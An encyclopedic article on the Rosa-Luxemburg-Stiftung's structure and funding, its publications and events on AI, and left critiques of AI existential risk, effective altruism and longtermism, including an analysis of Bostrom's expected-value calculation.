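# The Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung and the critique of AI existential risk, longtermism and effective altruism

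## The foundation, and what existential risk and longtermism mean

The Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung (Rosa Luxemburg Foundation) is a German political foundation for education and research, funded mostly by the federal government and close to the socialist party Die Linke ("The Left"). It is named after the Marxist theorist and co-founder of the German Communist Party, whom soldiers murdered in January 1919. Its authors and guests discuss rents, war and the far right, and in recent years also artificial intelligence. Over the same years, writers on the wider left have attacked the fear that machines more capable than people might wipe out humanity. They have also attacked effective altruism and longtermism, two bodies of thought that helped make this fear prominent. How far the foundation takes part in this dispute depends on which authors and guests are taken to speak for it.

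### The foundation and its party

"Stiftung" means foundation, but the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung is legally a registered association. Ordinary foundations live on the returns from their capital, and it has little or none. In its anniversary history, *35 Years of the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung*, the foundation traces its origins to a circle of East German academics who set it up in East Berlin in 1990, as the institutes where they had worked were closing. It first received federal money in 1999, when it got €2.1 million. For 2025 it expected €74.4 million.

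Each political foundation's share of the federal funds depends on its party's average result over the last four federal elections. Die Linke won 8.8 per cent in February 2025, far more than most people had expected, but the foundation's share still went down. In *It's a Huge Relief*, Daniela Trochowski, then its executive director, told the foundation's press officer, Alrun Kaune-Nüsslein (2025), that the party's 11.9 per cent from 2009 was about to drop out of the average and that the foundation close to the far-right AfD was entering the count for the first time. Trochowski expected the share to fall from around 9.9 to 8.49 per cent.

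In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court held that state funding for political foundations needed a law of its own, not just an ordinary budget act. The jurist Sina Fontana (2023) reminded the Bundestag's interior committee of this ruling in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Finanzierung politischer Stiftungen*. The resulting *Stiftungsfinanzierungsgesetz* (2023) ties each foundation to one party, which must recognise it, but requires the foundation to be independent of that party in law and in practice and to keep its distance. A foundation qualifies once its party has sat in the Bundestag for three consecutive terms, and loses the money if the party then fails to enter the Bundestag twice in a row.

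So the foundation depends on Die Linke for its existence but is not allowed to work for it. People still move between the two. Bernd Riexinger, whom the foundation's members elected as its chair in November 2025, co-led the party from 2012 to 2021, according to the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation (2025). Ines Schwerdtner worked for the foundation before becoming the party's co-chair in 2024, and delegates re-elected her in June 2026 alongside a new co-chair, Luigi Pantisano, according to *Germany* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW. The foundation's statutes, summarised on its page *Boards and Assemblies*, bar anyone on a federal or state party board from sitting on the foundation's board.

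The foundation has its head office in Berlin. Each of the 16 German states also has its own state foundation, an independent association with its own board; the one in Berlin goes by the name Helle Panke. The foundation's map of foreign offices shows 26 cities, including New York, Brussels, São Paulo and Hanoi. The foundation employs almost 300 people and holds around two thousand events a year. According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), it supports about 1,000 students and doctoral candidates with scholarships.

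The foundation also publishes LuXemburg, a free magazine that has appeared since 2009. Its editors describe it as the discussion organ of a plural left, meant to bring analyses and strategies together across currents and schools. They say it publishes three issues a year, but the library catalogue KrimDok lists two a year since 2023.

### Who speaks for it

The General Assembly is formally the foundation's highest body. Its 150 members meet at least once a year, set the focus of the work and elect the Executive Board, which currently has 13 members and defines the basic principles. Decisions of either body carry this formal authority, as do comments made in the foundation's name or by its leaders in their official capacity. One such decision is the board's choice of five priorities: the fight against the right, social and ecological transformation, social infrastructure and rights, peace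 and security policy, and "diagnosis of the times". AI is not listed by name, though the last heading is broad enough to include it. The foundation lists several official comments, including a call for a ceasefire in Gaza that its chair and executive director issued in February 2024.

Signed articles, by contrast, may not represent the foundation's position. According to the legal notice on the website of IRGAC, a research group on authoritarianism that the foundation runs with the University of Potsdam, contributions under an author's name "do not necessarily reflect" the position of either institution. An older site that belongs to the foundation alone has the same sentence in its *Imprint*. The disclaimer is boilerplate, but it fits how the foundation works. Erhard Korn, for many years head of the state foundation in Baden-Württemberg, complained in an interview for the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung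 history that people around the head office publish on whatever interests them, even if it has little to do with the key areas. The same book lists a wide range of political views among the foundation's lasting sources of conflict.

A guest lecture commits the foundation to even less. Someone on the staff, or in one of the state foundations, thought the speaker worth hearing, and hosts sometimes invite people they disagree with. If a state foundation hosted the lecture, the Berlin board may have had no part in the decision.

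Signed articles and guest talks are still some evidence of the foundation's views. The phrase "not necessarily" allows that the foundation may agree with them, and editors who publish one line of argument for years but never its rival have shown a preference. But an editorial preference is weaker than an institutional position, so it is fair to attribute the view in a signed article to its author and note that the foundation published it.

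### What supporters mean by the terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long at Oxford, gave the term "existential risk" its standard meaning. His paper *Existential Risks* classifies dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A danger is terminal if they cannot, as with the death of one person or the genocide of a people. An existential risk is both global and terminal. His later paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) uses a definition that covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for a desirable future.

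Under the second half of that definition, a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if it killed no one. *Philosophy Against the Present*, a critical essay in the journal UMBAU, points out that Bostrom would also count it as an existential catastrophe if humanity forever lost the chance to become "posthuman", for instance as minds running as software. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, defines an existential risk more briefly in his book *The Precipice* (2020), as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

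Bostrom defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field that matters. The definition does not specify how such an intellect works or what goals it has.

Effective altruism is both an idea and a movement. William MacAskill, one of its founders, describes it as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and then acting on the answer. Its main early example was the antimalarial bednet, which is cheap and saves a measurable number of lives. Many effective altruists still give to causes of that kind and take little interest in the distant future.

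Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that future people matter, that there could be a great many of them, and that what we do now can make their lives better or worse. Strong longtermism, which MacAskill defended with the philosopher Hilary Greaves, is the view that effects on the far future matter most when we judge our options. A person can accept longtermism without accepting strong longtermism. Critics often treat all these ideas as parts of a single ideology, which some call TESCREAL, but supporters define them separately and do not all hold the same ones.

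### Bostrom's calculation

The argument that gives existential risk its extraordinary weight fits into three lines. Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, each living for a century:

10^9 people × 10^9 years ÷ 10^2 years per life = 10^16 lives

Now suppose that somebody reduces the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10^-2 and a millionth is 10^-6, so the reduction is

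10^-6 × 10^-2 = 10^-8

and its expected value, meaning the size of the gain times the chance of getting it, is

10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives.

That is a hundred million lives. Bostrom considers this figure conservative because it leaves out space colonies and software minds. Including software minds raises his estimate of what the future could hold to 10^54 years of subjective life.

The multiplication is correct, so any disagreement must be about its inputs. David Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series of posts on how such estimates become inflated, begins with this passage.

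The figure of 10^16 is the number of people who could live, but the calculation uses it as the number who will live if the catastrophe does not happen. That is right only if humanity also survives every later danger for ten million centuries. If Ord's one in six were the risk in every century forever, which Ord does not believe, humanity could expect about five more centuries after this one. With a billion people in each, that is 5 × 10^9 future lives, and cutting this century's risk by 10^-8 would be worth about fifty of them. Bostrom may instead mean the total risk over the whole billion years. The product then stands, but even a cut of 10^-8 becomes very hard to achieve, because it has to last through everything that comes afterwards.

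Supporters answer that the danger is not constant. They think humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, and that if it gets through, the risk will fall to nearly nothing and stay there. That would restore the large number, but it also makes the calculation depend on a forecast about the next few hundred years and a fairly optimistic one about everything after that.

The argument depends just as much on its moral premise. Bostrom counts a person who never comes to exist as a loss on the same scale as a person who dies. This fits total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it. Many people think instead that extinction would be terrible for those it killed, but that nobody is wronged by never having been born. If only the roughly eight billion people now alive count, the same reduction in risk is worth 8 × 10^9 ×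 10^-8, or eighty lives.

The argument ranks an effort that changes nothing in 99,999,999 cases out of 100,000,000 above saving a million people for certain. Someone who accepts the first two premises may still balk at this. Bostrom also assumes the 10^-8 reduction in risk without deriving it from any project that would achieve it. A project that backfired and raised the risk by the same amount would do expected harm equal to the loss of a hundred million lives. No one could measure a change that small, so no one could tell whether a project had raised or lowered the risk.

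### Why AI, and who needs longtermism

Supporters apply this reasoning to AI because a superintelligence with goals its makers did not intend might be impossible to stop or correct. That could lead to extinction or a permanent loss of human control, both of which fall under Bostrom's definition. According to UMBAU, Greaves and MacAskill suppose that there could be 10^24 future lives, that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.001 per cent, and that $1 billion of well-aimed research would cut that chance by a hundredth, so that $100 would save a trillion lives. Those figures actually give ten billion lives per $100. The result is a trillion if the $1 billion reduces the risk by 0.001 percentage points, which is presumably what Greaves and MacAskill meant. Both results are far more than the same money could save through bednets, and both depend on the premises above.

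The fear of AI extinction does not depend on longtermism. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *The case for reducing existential risks*, argues for putting survival first because a civilisation that continues to exist can still solve its other problems. A reader can agree with that while caring only about people now alive. If AI had even a one per cent chance of killing everyone within a few decades, removing that chance would save an expected eighty million of the eight billion people alive today. Many who worry about AI reason this way. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling on governments and companies to treat extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not mention the far future. Objections to longtermism do not address this reasoning, so a critic has to argue about whether AI could kill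 everyone and how likely that is.

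## What the foundation's publications and events say about AI

The foundation's authors and guests discuss who owns AI, who has to work with it or under it, and what the police, armies and schools do with it. They have mostly not addressed whether it could kill everyone. The physicist and writer Timo Daum (2018) makes the fullest argument in *Glaskugel der künstlichen Intelligenz* ("The Crystal Ball of Artificial Intelligence"), a nine-page online publication that the foundation issued at the end of that year.

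### Daum's route from platforms to AI

Daum wants to show why the left should concern itself with AI. He starts from the platform, a business that connects other people and earns money from their dealings. In an app store, for instance, programmers sell to customers under rules set by the owner. Platforms tend towards monopoly because of the network effect. A network becomes more useful to its members as more people join, so newcomers go where most people already are, and free services attract still more of them.

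All this activity leaves behind data, which Daum compares to iron ore that is worth little until somebody smelts it. In his comparison, AI does the smelting by extracting usable information from the data. By AI he means machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in large amounts of data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Such programs get better with more data, so the company with the most users can build the best services, which bring it more users and more data.

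One of Daum's examples is Netflix, which sorted its films and series into 2,000 categories and logged the habits of 250 million accounts. Netflix had recommended 80 per cent of what people watched, and Daum concludes that it could predict their choice four times out of five, before they knew it themselves. That does not follow, because people often watch whatever the start screen offers them. Even a mediocre recommender could reach 80 per cent. Netflix may have been steering its viewers more than predicting their choices, which would better fit Daum's larger point about the power of platform owners.

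The next step is to sell the predictions. Here Daum follows Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard professor who calls this business "surveillance capitalism". Companies record what people do, use part of the record to improve their services, and turn the rest into forecasts of what the same people will do next. Users supply the raw material without pay. People who buy a voice assistant are customers, but their commands also train the system, and their profiles go to advertisers.

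Daum then compares AI to the assembly line, which made factories more efficient and gave managers power over the people who worked on it. AI likewise lets companies get more value from their users' unpaid activity and monitor their digital workforce. He saw the beginning of a stage he calls "platform capitalism 2.0", in which the companies in Silicon Valley and China that already controlled the platforms would also control access to AI services.

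Daum does not mention superintelligence or extinction anywhere in the text. He mentions the older ambition of building machines that think like people, but sets it aside. Borrowing a phrase from the computer scientist Pat Langley, he calls the AI systems of 2018 learned idiots, gifted in one field and useless outside it. That described a Go program well enough, but a single chatbot of the kind released since 2022 can write, program and give advice. Daum wrote before such systems existed and gives no reason why one could not become dangerous, so his silence on superintelligence is weak evidence of what he thinks about it.

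Daum's forecast of who would profit has held up better than his reason for it. He thought that Google's data, combined with the skills of DeepMind, the AI company it bought in 2014, would keep competitors from catching up for years. But in November 2022 OpenAI, which owned no large platform, released ChatGPT, which it had trained largely on text from the open web. Microsoft, one of the giants on Daum's list, still profited because OpenAI ran its models on Microsoft's computers.

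Cecilia Rikap, a researcher at University College London, studies dependence of this kind. The foundation hosted her in Berlin on 5 March 2025 for a live recording of the podcast Future Histories. According to the event announcement, the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung's *Monopoly of the Tech Giants* (2025), she was to explain how big technology companies profit from knowledge that smaller companies, universities and public laboratories create. The announcement does not mention AI, but Rikap discussed it in October 2026 in an interview with a different publisher, the Green European Journal's *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026). She complains that people marvel at AI as wonderful or horrible, and always as extremely powerful, without asking who develops it and for what purposes. She also thinks that critics of inequality give too much attention to loud far-right figures such as Elon Musk, and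 her own book is about Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

### Talks on work, climate, war and the mind

Most of the foundation's record on AI consists of events. Their announcements give speakers, titles and at most a few paragraphs of description, so they show which topics the organisers considered worth an event but not what the speakers argued.

Work is the most common topic in the foundation's publications and events on AI. In October 2018 a panel took place at the foundation whose organisers, a research group that received money from the German trade unions' Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, called AI "the next step in the progress of capitalist technology". The Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung's event notice, *Artificial Intelligence and Capitalism* (2018), lists the foundation only as a supporter. Phoebe Moore, then at the University of Leicester, was scheduled to speak about "humans as resource". The Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung's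 Hamburg state foundation was later involved in Moore's German publication *Künstliche Intelligenz und "smarte" Arbeit* (2020), on the political economy of integrating people and machines.

The Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung's *The New Tech Worker Movement* (2019) advertised a June 2019 discussion about engineers and designers who had begun to see themselves as workers, with the founders of the American magazine Logic and Ines Schwerdtner, now co-chair of Die Linke. The foundation's office for the Southern Cone of South America later paid for a study by a Chilean research institute, Fundación SOL (2026), on the threats and opportunities AI presents for workers, and especially for trade unions. The institute did the research in July and August 2025.

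Other texts and events deal with the power of companies and the state over citizens. In May 2017 the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale gave the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung's lecture *How to hold algorithms accountable* (2017). The foundation advertised it by saying that online corporations now set the rules for who gets a job or a loan. *Big Tech und die Pandemie* (Maschewski and Nosthoff, 2021), published in the foundation's magazine LuXemburg, discusses the role of the large technology companies in the pandemic. The foundation also listed a talk on AI in the police and public authorities, scheduled for 23 November 2026 in Friedberg as part of a series on AI.

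The state foundations of Baden-Württemberg, Bremen and Hamburg covered the widest range, with four talks in 2024 under the title "AI, Climate, Crisis, War". The flyer, the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung's *KI, Klima, Krise, Krieg* (2024), has only names, places and titles:

- Simon Schaupp of the University of Basel, in Hamburg on 10 July, on AI and the ecological crisis.
- The computer scientist known as tante, in Karlsruhe in October, on "monsters, monopolies and questions of power" and whether AI and democracy are opposed.
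- Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London, in Bremen in November, on autonomous weapons and the moral challenge of systematic killing.
- The journalist Nina Scholz, in Hamburg in October or November, on AI and labour struggles.

The "monsters" in the second title could be superintelligent machines or the companies that own them. The flyer does not settle it.

A panel in Berlin on 30 March 2026 came closer to the philosophy behind existential risk. It took place in the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung's library, and junge Welt's listing, *On Living and Computing* (2026), names Helle Panke, the Berlin state foundation, as the organiser. The speakers were Giuseppe Longo, a research director emeritus in Paris; Lindsay Lerman, a novelist and philosopher; and Adam Nocek, a philosopher of technology at Arizona State University. Helle Panke's announcement, *AI from Nowhere* (2026), presents all three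 as critics of the view that living and thinking are fundamentally computation.

If that view is right, any machine that runs the same computation as a brain also thinks, whatever it is made of. Bostrom needs something like this view to include software minds in his count of future lives. The danger from AI would remain even if the view were wrong, because a program does not have to be alive, or think as people do, to cause a catastrophe. Neither Bostrom nor extinction appears in the announcement, so this connection cannot be attributed to the panel.

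### Lankau on AI in schools

Three weeks later Ralf Lankau, a professor at Offenburg University of Applied Sciences, gave a talk for the foundation on AI, smartphones and learning robots in the classroom. His slides, *Künstliche Intelligenz oder natürliche Resilienz?* ("Artificial Intelligence or Natural Resilience?") (Lankau, 2026), consist mostly of quotations and short theses.

Lankau criticises people who expect machines to take over teaching. He quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who promised in 2023 that every child would have an infinitely patient and knowledgeable AI tutor, and Bill Gates, who expects people will soon be unnecessary "for most things". He also criticises German education officials for believing that AI will relieve teachers of preparing lessons and marking work. Lankau thinks computers can standardise procedures but cannot automate understanding, which grows out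 of conversation with a teacher the pupil trusts.

As evidence, he cites a 2023 statement by Sweden's Karolinska Institute that research has shown that digitalisation in schools seriously harms learning. He also cites the worldwide fall in scores on PISA, the international school test. The statement is about digital technology in schools generally, so it supports caution about screens more than conclusions about AI tutors. The PISA scores are even weaker evidence, because they fell in years when the pandemic also closed schools.

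Lankau's slides also contain the only reference to extinction in any of these documents, though other speakers may well have raised the subject at the foundation's many events. Lankau quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1947 that the most anyone could do was to keep the new science of cybernetics away from the most irresponsible and venal engineers. On the next slide he applies that description to Sam Altman, Jeff Bezos, Bill Gates and others. He then shows the one-sentence statement of 2023 on the risk of extinction from AI, which Altman and Gates both signed, in German and without comment. He may have meant it as an admission by the makers or as an example of their self-importance, but nothing on the slide shows which.

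At the end, Lankau says that data-processing machines have no will or consciousness and are tools for people. This would not be enough to answer the 2023 statement, since a system could pursue a goal its makers did not intend without being conscious. His last demand is that AI must be controllable and people must not be. People who fear a superintelligence would readily agree that AI must be controllable, though Lankau is thinking of software that steers children.

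### What the authors propose

None of these authors compares their proposals with policies to prevent extinction or presents them as an alternative. Daum wrote more than four years before the 2023 statement, and Lankau quotes it only in passing.

Daum's proposal concerns ownership. Others had called for a European "CERN for AI", named after the public physics laboratory near Geneva, so that Europe could keep up with the United States and China. Daum instead uses the name for a public research institution, independent of private capital, that would open the platforms and their data to everyone. It would also be a place to debate what algorithms should aim at and what data should be collected for. He compares the result to a public library.

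CERN is a good model in one respect, because key technologies of the web began there and are still in the public domain. But CERN built its own machines with money from its member states, while Daum's institution would need data that private companies hold. He writes that the left must raise the question of ownership, but does not say whether states should buy the data, force the companies to share it or take over the companies.

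The plan is also hard to reconcile with his own account of surveillance. If a public body opened up everything the platforms know about their users, those users would have even less privacy, unless someone anonymised the data first. Daum leaves such matters for the institution to debate. Lankau wants schools to collect as little data as possible, keep control of it, delete it on request and never build profiles of minors. He also wants screen-free nurseries and primary schools, a nationwide ban on private smartphones and tablets, and money for teachers instead of equipment. Where schools do use computers, he wants them to own the machines and run open-source software that sends no data back to the manufacturer.

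The two also differ over regulation. Lankau relies partly on European law, including the data protection regulation and the AI Act. Daum quotes Zuboff's remark that asking surveillance capitalists to respect privacy is like asking Henry Ford to build every Model T by hand, and he has little hope for more competition or transparency. If he is right, the laws Lankau relies on forbid practices the companies depend on, and the companies will resist or evade them. Those laws do have the advantage of already existing, unlike Daum's institution.

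The organisers of the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung's 2019 discussion reported the most concrete labour demands, which came from employees of technology companies. Amazon staff had petitioned for a choice in what they build and a say in how others use it. Google workers wanted better pay and conditions for contractors, and an end to the company's contracts with the Pentagon and with ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. Fundación SOL adds that trade unions around the world fear for jobs and need more effective ways to influence how employers organise production.

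The demand about the Pentagon is also the only proposal on war in these documents. The flyer for the 2024 series does not reveal whether Schwarz would ban autonomous weapons, or what Schaupp would do about AI's part in the ecological crisis. Employees who can refuse a military contract could also refuse to build a system they think might escape control, so people who fear extinction have a reason to support the Pentagon demand too. They have less reason to expect help from public ownership. A public laboratory would be under less pressure to sell a product early, but it could still build a dangerous system, and Daum proposes no rule for that case.

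## The left critique of longtermism and effective altruism

The Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung has no known publication or event that names longtermism, effective altruism or TESCREAL. The closest is the Berlin panel on living and computing, which Helle Panke ran in a series on the diversity of socialist thought. Critics who attack these ideas by name have appeared elsewhere. Rainer Mühlhoff, who teaches the ethics of AI in Osnabrück, won a 2026 book prize from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, the foundation close to the Social Democrats. Mühlhoff's page *New Book "AI and the New Fascism" (Reclam Verlag)* lists dozens of talks and interviews, none at the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung. Neither Max Schnetker, a doctoral researcher in Bonn, nor the philosopher Émile Torres is among the foundation's known authors and speakers on AI. The foundation holds so many events that one of the three may have spoken at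 one, but that would not make their arguments the foundation's.

### The TESCREAL bundle

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, made their case in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym covers seven movements. Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human lives and abilities, and the extropians were a libertarian group of transhumanists in the 1990s. Singularitarians expect intelligent machines to set off runaway progress. Modern cosmists want to spread minds through space. The rationalists are an online community, founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose members train themselves to reason better. The last two are effective altruism and longtermism.

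Gebru and Torres trace the bundle back to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. They argue that the later movements kept the ambition to perfect humanity and the habit of ranking people by intelligence, and that these movements share members and donors. Some of those people went on to fund or run AI laboratories. Gebru and Torres say this is why the industry pursues artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly any intellectual task, when it could build programs for defined tasks.

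They also argue on engineering grounds that researchers should stop trying to build AGI, because nobody can test whether it is safe. An engineer can test a translation program because everyone knows what it should do, but they say AGI has no such specification.

Torres presented the thesis in the left-wing magazine Jacobin in 2025, arguing that many technology leaders look forward to digital successors replacing human beings and see this as progress.

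*How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026), the text of a talk by Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, documents many of the ties between transhumanism, existential risk research and effective altruism. Nick Bostrom joined the extropians' email list as a graduate student, as did Yudkowsky at some point, and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. By 2006 Toby Ord was working with Bostrom, five years before Ord and William MacAskill gave effective altruism its name. Their funding also overlaps. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to start two institutes that study existential risk, and one of them, the Future of Life Institute, received $650 million from the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin in 2021.

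The personal and financial ties are real, at least between transhumanism and the study of existential risk, but they are looser for the rest of effective altruism. Crary says that longtermism came before effective altruism, which is true of Bostrom's ideas. But the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in his review of *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, a 2023 book of critical essays that Crary co-edited, says the movement began with charity evaluators that set out to help people alive today. Pettigrew has given to such charities for years, kept giving to them when the movement turned to the far future, and wrote an argument against that turn. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, goes further than Crary and calls the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism", arguing that its leaders and funders used it to make transhumanism look like a natural extension of foreign aid. Overlapping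 careers don't establish such a plan, since a person can care about malaria and about AI for separate reasons.

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan objects that the bundle treats different movements as one, and asks whether the label is informative. The best reason to doubt it is that people inside the bundle disagree about the race to AGI, which the label is meant to explain. Yudkowsky belongs to the bundle by any definition, yet he wants the United States to halt AI research and destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. The "accelerationists", some of them from the same circles, want AI as fast as possible. If the bundle's ideas drive the race, it is odd that one of the people most steeped in them wants to stop it.

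Torres could reply that a religion also has quarrelling sects, and both camps think that AGI is possible and that humanity's fate may depend on it. That is a fair answer, but it makes TESCREAL a name for shared assumptions from which people draw opposite conclusions about what to build. The technology site heise online takes roughly this view in *Missing Link*, calling the acronym an interpretation of several currents that people do not necessarily hold as a unified worldview.

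The eugenics charge has a different weakness, which is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also pioneered regression, but nobody rejects regression for that reason. Transhumanists, as Brennan defines them, also want people to have access to enhancements such as much longer lives or new senses, and do not propose to control who has children.

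Knowing where an idea came from can still help a critic decide what to examine. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), Crary cites a 2013 thesis by the longtermist Nick Beckstead, who argued that people in rich countries are more innovative and productive, so saving their lives matters substantially more for humanity's future. Beckstead later added a note denying that such lives are worth more in themselves and saying that public health should generally put worse-off countries first. The reasoning is objectionable regardless of its origins, and it follows fairly directly from valuing a life by its effects on the far future.

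Claims about donors' motives need the same care. In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021), Torres wrote that cynical readers might suspect Tallinn, who had an estimated $900 million, of playing down climate change because it would probably not harm him personally. That may be true, and funders' interests are a reason to check the work they fund, but those interests don't determine whether warming could end civilisation.

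The engineering argument is the paper's strongest, and it doesn't depend on this history. Someone who fears superintelligence can accept all of it, since nobody should rush to build a system that can't be tested.

### Crary on effective altruism

Crary began her own case with animals. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), she argues that the movement has succeeded mainly because it fits well with the political and economic institutions behind some of the harms it addresses. She builds this argument on two older criticisms.

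Economists and political theorists made the first critique, known as the institutional critique. Effective altruists like to measure what a single action achieves in the short run, often in quality-adjusted life years (one is a year of life in perfect health). A trial can measure the effect of a medical treatment this way, but not easily that of a campaign to change who owns the land. Money therefore goes to work whose results are easy to measure, and the institutions that keep causing the suffering don't change.

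Crary's example is Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities for donors. In 2019 it gave nine organisations one of its two highest ratings. At least eight of them dealt with farmed animals, and six of those eight worked mainly for better conditions within industrial farming. The evaluator explained that it was more confident in its estimates of short-term improvements than in its estimates of long-term change to the system. Leiter Reports' *Against Effective Altruism* (2021), a post on a widely read philosophy blog, calls the institutional critique the "really decisive" one.

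Crary reports that Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer accept part of the critique, conceding that effective altruism has relied too heavily on what it can measure. They reply that nothing in its principles excludes social movements, and that effective altruists should use history and social theory to judge such movements. On this view, the critique is advice on how to practise effective altruism better.

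Crary thinks that answer fails, and she draws on the second criticism, which is about moral knowledge, to explain why. Effective altruists try to judge from no particular standpoint. Like the Oxford philosophers Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, she holds that some values are visible only to a person with the right sensibility and experience. Someone who does not know the history of a racist institution will not see what is wrong with it, however good the data. She also denies that there is a single scale of "most good", because helping others and giving people what they are owed are separate aims within morality. She argues that when justice comes first, the result is the morally best one, so it makes no sense to say that a better outcome was lost.

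This claim is much stronger than the institutional critique requires, and harder to believe. Pettigrew accepts that the people affected often know what outsiders miss. Campaigns for imitation meat, for instance, do little in poor American neighbourhoods where the products are too expensive and the shops do not stock them. But he points out that even people who live with social problems can't easily see their causes, so they need evidence as well. They also still have to compare options, as when an anti-racist group with one organiser has to choose between two campaigns.

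Pettigrew's hardest example is Singer, who paid for his mother's care when she had Alzheimer's disease and later said it was probably not the best use of the money. Five years in a British nursing home cost about £200,000. Effective altruists estimate that £4,000 prevents one child's death, so that sum would prevent fifty. One of the book's contributors faults Singer for doubting a decision that love and duty justified. Pettigrew thinks the decision may have been permissible, but that the figures should make anyone hesitate.

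The case for giving to the global poor also does not depend on giving everyone equal weight. Suppose £4,000 would either prevent a child's death abroad or buy chairs for a local community centre. A donor who counts neighbours ten times as much as strangers should still save the child, unless the chairs are worth more than a tenth of a child's life. Pettigrew answers the complaint that such giving is paternalistic by pointing to GiveDirectly, a charity long recommended by effective altruists, which gives cash without conditions to very poor families in Kenya, Uganda and Rwanda. This is redistribution, but it does not address the question of why the families were poor.

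Crary is right that effective altruism is biased towards the measurable, and effective altruists admit it. Her claim that the movement protects harmful institutions is less secure. She allows that better conditions on farms reduce pain and might hasten the end of the industry, though she thinks they might also prolong it. To show protection, she needs a case where the movement's money or ratings weakened people who were changing the system. She says that animal groups with poor ratings lost funding and that others changed their missions to suit the evaluators, but she gives no figures. The argument also does not extend easily to bednets, because handing them out is unlikely to stop people from organising a union.

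Pettigrew compares the dispute to Rosa Luxemburg's 1899 attack on the socialist Eduard Bernstein for giving up revolution in favour of gradual reform. Crary's side accuses effective altruists of the same thing, and they answer that they are in no position to change the social system. Pettigrew replies that this is no excuse by their own method, because longtermists will fund a tiny increase in the tiny chance of a wonderful future, and revolutionaries propose much the same bargain. Revolutions can end in disaster, but so can a very long future. He thinks the evidence lets reasonable people disagree about which outcome is more likely. Effective altruists who dismiss revolution out of hand should find the comparison embarrassing, though revolutionaries who argue this way face every objection to Bostrom's calculation.

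### Crary on longtermism

The 2023 essay extends the charge to longtermism, which Crary considers worse. She wrote it soon after FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022. MacAskill had advised Bankman-Fried ten years earlier to earn a lot to give a lot, and FTX's charitable fund had committed $14 million to MacAskill's main organisation. Crary calls the suspected fraud a sideshow. Her objection, which would stand even if every donor were honest, is that longtermists treat the economy that made their donors rich as off limits and invite those donors to see themselves as saviours of the world.

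Crary's best evidence is what longtermists write about the climate. She quotes MacAskill's "best guess" that some people would survive even fifteen degrees of warming, and Ord's view that thirteen degrees would be a calamity but not an existential catastrophe. If extinction is the measure, a disaster that kills billions but leaves some survivors can rank below a less likely one that kills everyone. Ord thinks environmental damage is more likely to cause extinction indirectly, by destabilising politics and so raising the risk of other catastrophes, but Crary sees no reason why that should make it less urgent than AI. Longtermists usually reply that the climate already gets far more money and attention, so an extra pound does more elsewhere. This is a reason to give elsewhere, but it does not show that warming is less dangerous.

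The essay explicitly targets both weak and strong longtermism, which makes it somewhat less accurate. Crary argues that if trillions of future lives outweigh everything else, the calculation could justify letting millions of people die now. That is a serious objection to strong longtermism in its total utilitarian form, but weak longtermism doesn't depend on that calculation.

Singer's objection is more modest than Crary's. He doubts that humanity is at a unique turning point, but argues that even if it is, helping people out of poverty and into school is as likely as almost anything to improve the future. That help would be worth giving in any case. Crary rejects this position too, because Singer still adds up well-being. But Singer has shown that one can use that method and still put the poor first, so the method alone does not lead to the neglect she describes.

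In the 2026 talk Crary also doubts that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, will ever become agents, because agency requires stepping back from an impulse and asking whether one should act on it. Whether they can become agents in that demanding sense may still be an open question. But companies now sell language models that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, so they are already agents in the ordinary sense, which is the one that matters for the danger.

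### Schnetker's "spirit" of digital capitalism

Schnetker asks what longtermism does for the people who believe it, whereas Crary asks whether it is good moral theory. Schnetker's model is Max Weber's study of Protestantism. Weber argued that Calvinists, who believed God had already chosen whom to save, looked for signs of their own salvation in disciplined work. They also disapproved of luxury, so they reinvested their profits. In Weber's account, a religious belief thus helped to produce the habits that early capitalism depended on.

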